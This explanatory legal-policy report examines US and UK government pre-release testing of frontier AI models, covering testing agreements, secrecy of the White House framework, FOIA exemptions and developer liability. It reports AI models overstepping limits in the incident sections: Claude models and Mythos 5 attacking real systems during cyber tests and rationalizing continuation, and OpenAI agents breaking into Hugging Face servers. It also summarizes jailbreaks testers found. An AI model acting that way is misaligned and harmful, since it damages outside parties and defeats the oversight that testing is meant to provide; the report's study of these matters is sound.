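The first agreements date from August 29, 2024, when CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. The memoranda gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do and often creates few duties a court would enforce.

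Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the institute's 2025 change of name to CAISI as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Yet CAISI now tests mainly for national security risks. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* adds that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda that reflected the secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan.

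NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official description of the current arrangements. CAISI can evaluate models before and after public release and do related research. By May it had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, because testers can learn little about a model's weapons knowledge when safeguards block its answers. The agreements allow testing on classified systems, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

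That is better access than almost any outsider gets, but its purpose is narrow. The announcement concerns "national security-related capabilities and risks", such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, while most lawsuits against developers concern other things. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network doesn't measure how it talks to a suicidal teenager, or whether it would ignore a pressure alarm in a chemical plant. The total of 40 evaluations also doesn't show how long each one took, how many covered the same model, or how often a developer changed anything as a result.

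CAISI cannot block a release. The agreements are voluntary, and SecureWorld notes that the center lacks permanent legal standing. If its testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer and colleagues elsewhere in government, but the developer decides what to do. Officials could still pressure the developer in other ways, since the government is also a large customer, but releasing a model over CAISI's objections would not break any rule.

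In June 2026, an executive order added a second route for testing AI models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies will build a classified benchmark and decide which models cross its threshold. The government then asks developers of these "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days of access before the models are first released to selected partners. Providing access remains voluntary under the order.

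### The British institute says it does not certify

The UK AI Security Institute similarly gets access to models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, Shepparton News reports. The institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* commits it to assessing risks before and after deployment.

The institute has been unusually frank about the limits of its tests. techUK (2024), the trade association for British technology companies, reported that the institute intended its evaluations as early warnings and a "supplementary layer of oversight", not as stamps for safe or unsafe systems. It also reported that the institute was not a regulator and that companies would still decide whether to release their models. AISI gave a scientific reason for this caution in a post about how outsiders should evaluate models, writing that the field was "too nascent" for independent evaluations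 to act as a certification. An evaluator can report that it tried certain attacks for a certain time and that some of them worked, but this falls short of the confident assurance that a particular system is safe, which certification requires.

Developers have their own reasons to agree to testing. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for the institute's tests while repeating their objection that the British and American institutes use different methods. The objection is reasonable, since different tests could produce different results for the same model. It is also convenient for developers, who can cite their participation and, if the findings look bad, question the testers' methods.

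### The ARIA agreement, clause by clause

NIST has published templates for two other programs that involve AI companies. The agreements that OpenAI, Anthropic and the other frontier developers signed may differ from these templates in important ways, but the templates show how the same agency's lawyers think about responsibility when a company hands over a model.

NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement for Proprietary Software, Proprietary Data, and Non-Proprietary Data* is for a research program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). A company gives NIST access to a chatbot that helps with one of three tasks: avoiding television spoilers, planning meals or finding a route. NIST first checks that the chatbot does what the company claims. Red teamers then try to make it misbehave, and ordinary users chat with it while NIST records the conversations.

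The agreement's opening recitals state that NIST will not test systems for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes". Clause 12 requires the company to acknowledge this again and to promise not to "claim, infer, or imply" that the government endorses its product. Under these terms, a company could not honestly cite an ARIA result as proof that it met a government standard or that the government had been overseeing it.

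Clause 2 lets NIST use the company's software only for the research project and requires it to delete the software within 60 days of the project's end, apart from one copy kept as proof that it followed the rules. Clause 9 lets either side leave on 30 days' notice, so a company that dislikes the way an evaluation is going can withdraw. But NIST can keep using the answers it has already collected, which makes withdrawal less useful for hiding a bad result.

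Under clause 6, NIST may publish the results, its analysis and anonymized records of the conversations. The company may release its own chatbot's answers, but not the rest of the records. When NIST publishes those answers, the company may identify them as its own. This suggests that NIST's publications will not always name the company. If so, a developer can choose to identify itself only if its chatbot did well.

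Each side takes on very little liability in the last few clauses. Under clause 10, the company supplies its software without any warranty, so NIST could not complain that the model was unfit for its purpose. Clause 13 leaves claims over the conduct of NIST's employees to the Federal Tort Claims Act and other existing law, so NIST accepts no responsibility beyond what Congress has already imposed on it. The clause also cites the Anti-Deficiency Act, ruling out an open-ended promise to cover the company's losses. These clauses do not bind an injured outsider, who never signed the agreement, and nothing in the agreement shields the company from liability.

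### What consortium members may say

The second template is for NIST's AI consortium, a research group that companies, universities and other organizations can join. The 2023 version disclaimed any endorsement, required members to indemnify the government, and left national-security testing to a separate agreement. Members thus promised to cover the government's losses, the reverse of the indemnities that defense contractors seek from the government under Public Law 85-804.

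NIST widened the consortium's work in May 2026 and sent members an amended agreement. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* allow members only one public statement about their role. The approved wording is that the member "is collaborating with" NIST on a new measurement science, that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium, and that NIST "does not endorse any product or service used". Members may repost NIST's announcements, but they must send draft op-eds to the agency for clearance. NIST promises "appropriate action" against anyone who goes beyond these limits.

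These strict rules suggest that NIST expects companies to use membership as advertising. They may suit a consortium with many members and no product tests, where any hint of approval would be false. A frontier developer is in a different position because CAISI has tested its product. The 2024 and 2026 announcements of the frontier agreements describe the access and its purpose but don't mention endorsement or liability. If the agreements themselves restrict publicity, they still allow a good deal of it.

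### How developers cite the tests

OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5, the safety document it published with the model in August 2025, that CAISI and UK AISI had both evaluated the model and its safeguards. The company did not present this as a certificate. It disclosed that British testers had found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that defeats a model's safeguards) that got past every layer of protection, and said it was patching the flaw. Someone who saw only a summary might remember that two governments had checked the model, but not that the tests had found a serious weakness.

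A developer can truthfully say "the government tested our model before release" without violating a ban on claiming endorsement, at least on a literal reading. Many people would still hear the statement as approval. Evolv's publicity about its federal designation worked in a similar way. The Federal Trade Commission could act against Evolv over its performance claims, but it would have a harder case against a developer that mentioned a real test and let customers draw their own conclusions.

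Some customers do seem to draw these conclusions. Patience told CIO Dive that for corporate technology buyers the May agreements were a form of "political insurance", because a company that wants federal contracts takes a risk if its AI supplier is out of favor with the Commerce Department. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that taking part "signals responsibility and cooperation with government" and also stimulates demand for security products. These are the opinions of two people in the industry, neither of whom measured what buyers do. Patience's point is also about political favor more than safety. If buyers mainly want political favor, a disclaimer about certification would hardly affect them, since they never thought the test proved the model safe.

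Developers describe government tests differently after something goes wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved during a British evaluation. The next month, Anthropic pointed out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the model was "intentionally running without cyber safeguards" and that it "had been deliberately given internet access". Both statements are accurate, and the public needed them to understand the incident, but they also shift attention from the model's behavior to the testers' choices. A developer can thus cite its work with a government body as evidence of diligence before an accident, then blame that body afterward.

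### Flaws that the testers found

The case for these agreements rests on what the testers have found. In earlier work with Anthropic, CAISI found that people could get around the company's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, or by substituting characters. Anthropic then patched both weaknesses, according to SecureWorld. Neither trick sounds sophisticated, which makes the failure more worrying and the report from friendly testers more useful.

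OpenAI gave its own account in September 2025. CAISI had examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a method for hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and these reports led to engineering fixes and further training of the filters.

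These are substantial results. Whatever the agreement disclaims, a person whose accounts a hijacked agent would have emptied is better off because CAISI found the flaw first. Government testers can also know things that a company may not, since some of them work with classified information about how attackers operate or what makes a biological weapon dangerous. And a developer that receives a specific report can no longer claim it didn't know about the problem.

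Most of the evidence comes from the companies. They choose which findings to describe, and they have more reason to describe a flaw they fixed in a day than one they decided not to fix. Outsiders cannot calculate what share of findings led to a fix, and it is hard to know how many of these flaws the companies' own staff or paid consultants would have caught. The record supports the claim that government testers find real faults and that developers repair at least some of them, but not the stronger claim that a model is safe once they have finished.

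*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on September 9, 2026, gives good reason to doubt the stronger claim. Anthropic wrote that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misbehavior as severe as the cases it was investigating. It had never tried an exercise that both gave the model mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real and could not be solved within the permitted targets. It has since added one. An evaluator can only report on situations that someone thought to test, and Anthropic missed this one despite having full access to its models and far more staff than CAISI.

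### When the test causes the harm

Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity testing. An outside partner had built all the exercises. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. They were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

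No government body ran those exercises, but UK AISI ran the test that went wrong in Britain. It was evaluating models from Anthropic and OpenAI on two cyber challenges from July 25 to 28, 2026. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried unsuccessfully to insert malicious code into software that other people use. The institute knew of no real-world harm.

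UK AISI had chosen the conditions that made this possible. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the institute thought these choices might have contributed, along with the lack of explicit instructions telling the agents what they must not do on the internet.

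It is hard to assign fault for such an incident, and Anthropic revised its own view. In July it described the first three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that this was too generous to the models, which had read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. The models' behavior and the inadequate isolation could both have contributed.

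Suppose CAISI is evaluating a model in the United States with its safeguards removed, and the model shuts down an American hospital's appointment system for a week. The hospital could sue the federal government, but the discretionary-function exception would probably defeat the claim if officials had chosen a live internet connection to make the test realistic. The claim might survive if a technician had forgotten to close the connection, or if staff had ignored a binding rule that required isolation. A hospital in another country would probably have no claim. British law protects the state less. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the government liable for its employees' torts roughly as a private employer would be, although a claimant would still have to show that the testers owed it a duty of care.

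The hospital could also sue the developer, which would argue that the government had asked for a model without safeguards and then lost control of it. After *Hencely*, that defense works only to the extent that the government directed the specific behavior that caused the harm. Officials had asked for a model that would not refuse to attack a practice target, but not for one that would ignore signs that a target was real. The hospital's lawyers could quote Anthropic's own analysis to show that developers know the difference. The defense might also fail before a court reaches that question, because courts built it around procurement and it fits poorly with a testing agreement under which the government buys nothing.

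If a private firm had set up the exercise, as in Anthropic's four cases, the hospital would have a third possible defendant, probably one that is easier to sue. The firm has no immunity of its own, and a contractor that misconfigured a test against its instructions would be in roughly the same position as Fluor. But the firm might have far less money than the developer. An indemnity like the one in the 2023 consortium agreement could also, depending on its wording, require the developer to pay part of what the government owes. Involving a government tester therefore doesn't necessarily shift costs away from the developer.

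Foreseeability would be easier to prove now than in early July, when a developer or tester could have argued that nobody expected a model to behave this way. Since the summer, both have published detailed accounts of the behavior, and plaintiffs will quote them in a complaint against any defendant who repeats the mistake. UK AISI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion about its own duties. In its later analysis of the incident, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected", and described new work on isolation and monitoring.

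So far, the people involved have mostly answered for these incidents by explaining themselves. UK AISI ended the tests and published a 35-page technical report within about a week. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. It also widened its own search to 481 million transcripts after finding that the first search had missed some. This was more openness than the law required, and it produced a less flattering account than Anthropic's first one. But Anthropic set the terms of METR's access by agreement, and METR cannot fine anyone or order a change. British ministers and Parliament can at least impose consequences on UK AISI, a public body.

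### CAISI as tester and as industry's contact

CAISI looks for dangerous faults in companies' models, and it is also the office those companies contact when they want to work with the government. In its May announcement, NIST calls CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, joint research and the development of good practice.

A sensible argument for combining the two roles is that CAISI cannot demand a model, so it needs developers to trust it with unreleased versions. An adversarial agency without legal powers might receive nothing to test, whereas a company is more likely to hand over a model that lacks safeguards to people it already works with. Developers may also fix flaws faster when the tester can call the right engineer.

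But the argument depends on CAISI's lack of powers, which also makes the combination risky. If CAISI needs a developer's goodwill for the next evaluation, it has a reason to word the current one gently and to keep disagreements private. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards without needing a manufacturer's permission.

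CAISI also has few resources to resist pressure. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and its agreements cover five of the world's richest developers. It had no permanent leader in November. In the spring, White House officials forced out its director Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days in the job because of ties to Anthropic, according to SecureWorld. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left within months.

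The Burns episode suggests that politics, as well as industry, could influence government testing. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic when it objected to Burns, a tester who had worked there. One can see the objection as protection against a conflict of interest, since Burns would have been evaluating a former employer, although Burns had given up equity in Anthropic to take the job. One can also see it as a warning to staff about which companies to be friendly with. If politics affects the testing, developers in favor could get gentler evaluations than those out of favor, and the public would learn little about the models from either.

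In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the industry. Others thought being near the president could bring the center more attention and money. The critics' fear rests more on how the office is organized than on any known case of a changed finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to discover such a change.

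The newer program for testing hacking abilities concentrates authority in the director of the National Security Agency. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the June order lets the director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The same remedy could work for CAISI, which would remain industry's contact while a research center checked its results.

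By August, OpenAI, one of the companies that CAISI tests, had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News. OpenAI may sincerely believe in outside testing, and it has benefited from CAISI finding flaws. Supporting the center also carries little risk for a developer, because CAISI cannot stop it from releasing a model.

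## What partnerships keep out of public view

A government test can prove that a developer knew about a fault, but an injured person can use the result only if she obtains it. Agencies can withhold records on grounds that a company acting alone could not use, and some of those grounds hold up even in court. The most visible dispute over such records is about a seven-page document on AI testing that the White House finished in the summer of 2026 and has refused to publish.

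### The unpublished framework

The framework comes from Executive Order 14409 of June 2, which also created the benchmark for hacking abilities. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework had to set rules on confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual property for the government's early access to models. The order classified the benchmark and its threshold but not the framework. Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order also disclaimed any power to require licenses or advance clearance for models.

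Developers had some reason to doubt that the arrangement was really voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led to the worldwide suspension of two of the company's models, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its newest models to customers the government had vetted.

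On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete but would not describe it, saying only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials showed the final version to selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 reports that even these companies were essentially relying on memory.

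Some of the contents leaked anyway. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 says the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its employees' access and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, so it may be hard to establish later who was responsible for it.

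People who disagree about much else in AI policy objected to the secrecy. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill to put frontier AI under civilian oversight, said AI governance belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Other lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach, according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* adds that companies left out of the briefing may decline a review they know so little about. The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons.

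Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the government's framework for reviewing AI models before release under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government first released 132 pages, almost all of them redacted. On October 30, it withheld another 30 records in full. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes the government's list of these records, which includes the framework itself, a draft of the executive order, and 28 messages telling AI labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

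That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have spoken loosely, the document may contain a classified passage, or someone may have classified it afterward. General classification rules allow officials to classify a record after a member of the public has requested it, but only with a senior official's personal involvement. As of November 6, no court had ruled on the government's claims and the framework was still secret.

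### Classified tests

FOIA lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. The first covers properly classified information. Officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security, but they may not classify it to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment.

Classification can therefore cover an agency's test results and any copy it gives the developer, but it does not normally cover tests the developer ran on its own. A plaintiff can demand the records of those tests through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. The families in the chlorine leak example could get the developer's own records of missed alarms this way. They would have more trouble if the fault had shown up only in a classified exercise on defending a chemical plant from hackers.

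A journalist can ask the agency to declassify a record, or sue under FOIA. Judges usually defer to the government on national security, but they expect specific reasons for withholding a record. In September 2025, a federal judge in Washington found that "conclusory statements" from the intelligence director's office could not justify withholding some of its records, according to the Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025). Such a ruling may only lead the agency to write a better explanation rather than release the records. FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, a rule that Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) invoked from the start. The rule is a promising argument for releasing parts of the framework, since its seven pages seem unlikely to be equally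 sensitive.

Members of Congress do not need a security clearance to see classified information, and a committee can subpoena it or hear testimony in closed session. FOIA's exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, although courts have read this as protecting committees' access more than individual members'. Even so, a committee that reads a damning test result cannot easily disclose it to the public.

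### Trade secrets and cooperative research

Another FOIA exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government gets from someone else. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much money each store received in food stamps. Lower courts had generally required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement and held that information qualifies at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. AI developers keep most of their safety data private, and a testing agreement could easily include the government's promise to keep it private too.

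The exemption fits the government's own findings less well. If CAISI finds in its own tests that a model fails one time in twenty, the developer did not supply that figure, though CAISI might argue that it reveals something the developer did supply. A separate law fills much of this gap for cooperative research and development agreements between federal laboratories and companies. It lets the laboratory withhold results for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company produced them. NIST's AI consortium originally used such agreements, but it is unclear whether CAISI's agreements with frontier developers also qualify. If they do, a reporter might not learn how a model performed until long after it had left the market.

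The government cited the trade-secrets exemption for the 28 messages about trusted partners because it had compiled the names from developers' confidential customer lists. It also relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which keeps certain shared information from the public and protects companies from lawsuits over sharing it. A White House program called GOLD EAGLE, which collects reports of software flaws from AI companies and others, depends on those protections. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) notes that the protections lapsed for six weeks in 2025 and that Congress has since extended them only for short periods. Legislators have a chance to demand the program's terms before each extension.

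FOIA exemptions do not apply to discovery. A judge can order a developer to give trade secrets to the plaintiff's lawyers on the condition that the lawyers show them to nobody else. Trade-secret law is therefore a much smaller obstacle for an injured person who sues than for a reporter, who may have to wait for the documents to be used at trial or ask the judge to unseal them.

### The state secrets privilege

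The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit, even one between private parties. The Supreme Court defined it in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A bomber had crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board wanted the Air Force's accident report. The Court let the Air Force withhold it, although no judge had read it. The widows settled. In 2000, a daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy, which described missing heat shields and other failures. Her family said it contained no military secrets, but in 2005 a federal appeals court refused to reopen the case, reasoning that the Air Force might honestly have worried that the report would reveal how the bomber worked.

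Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, and the head of the responsible department must do so formally after personally considering the matter. The judge then excludes the evidence, and dismisses the suit if the plaintiff cannot prove her claim without it or the defendant cannot fairly defend itself. Otherwise, the case continues.

A military supplier can benefit greatly from this. In 1987, Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. One sailor's estate sued General Dynamics and other companies over the ship's defensive systems. The government intervened, and in *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics* (1991) the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal because nobody could show, without revealing secrets, how the systems should have performed. The companies won without having to show that the government had approved the design, which the contractor defense would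 have required. A developer whose model failed inside a classified targeting system could hope for the same result.

A developer whose model gave bad advice in an ordinary office probably could not use the state secrets privilege to end a lawsuit, even if the government had also tested that model in secret. The plaintiff could rely on public documentation, the model's answers and the developer's unclassified tests. In *Reynolds*, the government claimed the privilege but offered to let the widows question the surviving crew. If the privilege ends a suit, a congressional committee can still investigate in private, and Congress can compensate the victims by statute.

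### Government testers as witnesses

An evaluator who watched a model fail could be a plaintiff's best witness. But in *Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), the Supreme Court held that a court could not punish an FBI agent for following the attorney general's orders not to produce records. Most federal agencies now have rules that forbid employees to testify about their work without permission, and the Commerce Department's rules apply to CAISI.

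Agencies have a fair reason for these rules, because a small testing staff could otherwise spend its time testifying in other people's lawsuits. If an agency refuses to let an employee testify, the plaintiff's chances depend on the court. The Ninth and D.C. Circuits treat the request much like any other subpoena, so the judge weighs the need for the testimony against the burden. The Fourth Circuit asks only whether the refusal was arbitrary, which is harder to prove. Sovereign immunity generally prevents state courts from forcing federal employees to testify, so a plaintiff in state court has to bring a separate federal case against the agency.

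The developer's engineers who received the evaluator's report will often be easier to question. They can say when they learned of the fault and what they did about it, though they may not know how the test worked. A congressional committee can call the evaluator or the agency head to testify. A reporter can only ask, and an evaluator who talks without permission may lose her job.

### How much an attacker would learn

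The best argument for secrecy is that a detailed test of a dangerous ability can also serve as instructions. If evaluators found the exact wording that gets a model to help make a nerve agent, publishing it would help anyone trying to make one. Secrecy also keeps tests useful. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to handle them and little else, and one that knew the classified threshold could try to keep its model just below it.

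This argument justifies withholding prompts, test questions and working attacks. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a general account of the method, such as which risks the evaluators examined, how long they spent and whether the safeguards were on. OpenAI, for example, described the British jailbreak of GPT-5 without explaining how to repeat it.

Pass-or-fail results are a harder case because attackers can learn from a failure which model to try, though they learn very little from a pass. If the model is still unreleased, or the developer can fix the fault, delaying publication by a few weeks would remove most of the danger. But nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open model, so a published failure could remain useful to attackers for years.

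The case for secrecy is weakest for the terms of agreements. An attacker gains nothing from learning how long a developer must keep test results, whether it may show them to a court, or who can overrule the evaluators. But details of how the government guards an unreleased model could help a thief, and so could a list of trusted partners, who might have weaker security than the developer. Officials could black out those passages and publish the rest. Protect Democracy has said it does not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds, although it did ask for the names of participants.

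### Evidence that only an investigation creates

Government involvement can also produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. Hencely's suit against Fluor drew on an Army investigation that no private lawyer could have carried out on a base in Afghanistan. After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can inspect the wreckage, demand records and publish its findings. A federal statute keeps the Board's report, including its conclusion about the cause, out of damages suits, but plaintiffs can use its investigators' factual reports. The investigators can also testify about what they found, but they cannot give opinions on it.

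The United States has no comparable body for AI accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report in August. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate, and they used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how hundreds of AI agents had taken part in the attack. This detailed account came out within about six weeks, but it depended on OpenAI's permission, and a company that feared a lawsuit might have refused.

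The White House framework apparently would not have changed that. According to Axios, it has no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models, and existing state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, who can then question the company even if the public never sees the report.

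## Whether certification or passing a test protects a developer in court

If a government test result reaches court, an American jury can usually weigh it with the other evidence. A developer whose model passed has a better case than one whose model failed, but can still lose. Government approval seldom bars a claim unless a legislature has given it that effect, as Congress has done most clearly for certain medical devices.

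### Compliance as evidence of care

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of state law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under Section 4 of its 1998 Restatement on products liability, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the jury should take that into account but may still find the product defective.

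Negligence law has the same imbalance. Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who violates a statute without an excuse is automatically negligent if the statute was designed to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. Obeying the statute does not create a matching presumption of care, although juries can typically consider compliance, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers.

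The usual reason is that safety rules set a minimum. Officials may have written a rule years before the product existed, and the company generally knows more about its product than they do. Some states give compliance more weight than this, and others give it less. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal standard for the risk in question, or went through required federal premarket approval. An injured person can overcome the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the company misled the agency. In Pennsylvania, Justice Mundy's lead opinion in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023) kept evidence of compliance with industry and government standards out of strict products liability cases altogether.

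A voluntary test of an AI model has less legal weight than any of these rules. Failing it breaks no statute, so failure does not automatically make the developer negligent. Passing it would not trigger the Texas presumption either, because no federal rule required the test. The result is only evidence, which either side can use.

Suppose that in the chlorine leak example, the government's testers had run 500 simulated alarms and the model had missed four. The developer would say that it invited outside experts to look for faults, that the model caught 99.2 percent of the alarms, and that a careful company could reasonably have released it. The families would say that the developer knew from the four misses what could go wrong. They would also ask whether the testers had ever sounded many alarms at once, and whether the developer had retrained the model since. A test for an unrelated danger,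 such as assistance with biological weapons, would hardly help the developer's defense.

A good test result may still help a developer that loses in court avoid punitive damages. These generally require something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a danger, and a company can more easily deny acting that way if it submitted its model for testing and fixed the problems testers found. Some states go further and bar most punitive damages over drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved.

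### A pacemaker, a catheter and a nausea drug

Three Supreme Court decisions about medical products show how much the type of approval matters. In the first, *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued Medtronic after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. Medtronic argued that the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 barred her suit. That law forbids states to impose any safety "requirement" on a device that differs from the federal requirements or adds to them.

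Medtronic had sold the lead through a shortcut known as 510(k), which lets a company market a device if the FDA agrees that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 hours for full premarket approval. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the shortcut was "focused on equivalence, not safety", so the FDA had never required the lead to have any particular design, and Lohr's design claim could proceed. In its letter to Medtronic, the FDA had warned that describing the clearance as official approval would be misleading.

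Medtronic won in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). One of its balloon catheters had burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during surgery in 1996. Riegel's doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, although the label set a limit of 8 and advised against using it in arteries as calcified as Riegel's. This catheter had full premarket approval. The Court held 8–1 that the 1976 law barred the Riegels' claims that the design and label were unsafe under New York law.

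Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that premarket approval, unlike the 510(k) shortcut, "is federal safety review". The FDA had weighed the catheter's benefits against its dangers, and Medtronic could not make a change affecting safety without the agency's permission. Scalia thought a jury would do this weighing badly, because it sees the injured patient but not those the device helped. The Court left open one kind of suit, for damages caused by a violation of the FDA's own rules, because such a claim parallels federal law and adds nothing to it.

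Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented. Congress had passed the law after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured many women, and Ginsburg doubted that Congress meant to take away patients' right to sue without saying so or offering them any other compensation. She also quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who had written that even the most thorough review may miss a danger. The majority answered that the text barred these suits, whatever Congress had in mind. That may well be the right reading of the statute, but it leaves a patient with no remedy if the FDA makes an honest mistake.

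Few devices get this protection. In 2005, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through the shorter 510(k) process and gave premarket approval to 32, about 1 percent of the total.

The Court treated drugs differently from the catheter, although the FDA reviews both thoroughly. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it let a patient keep her verdict against a drug maker. Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected Phenergan, Wyeth's nausea drug, directly into a vein and some of it reached an artery. The FDA had approved the label, which warned about arteries but did not tell clinicians to use a safer intravenous drip. The trial judge told jurors they could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements, but that compliance did not establish that the warnings were adequate. They awarded $7.4 million, which the judge reduced to account for an earlier settlement.

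Wyeth had no preemption clause to rely on, because Congress had passed one for devices but never for prescription drugs. An FDA regulation also let the company add a stronger warning without waiting for approval, so it could have obeyed both federal and state law. At least 20 people had suffered similar amputations before Levine. Wyeth would have needed clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, but the trial judge found that the agency had given no more than "passing attention" to the choice of injection method.

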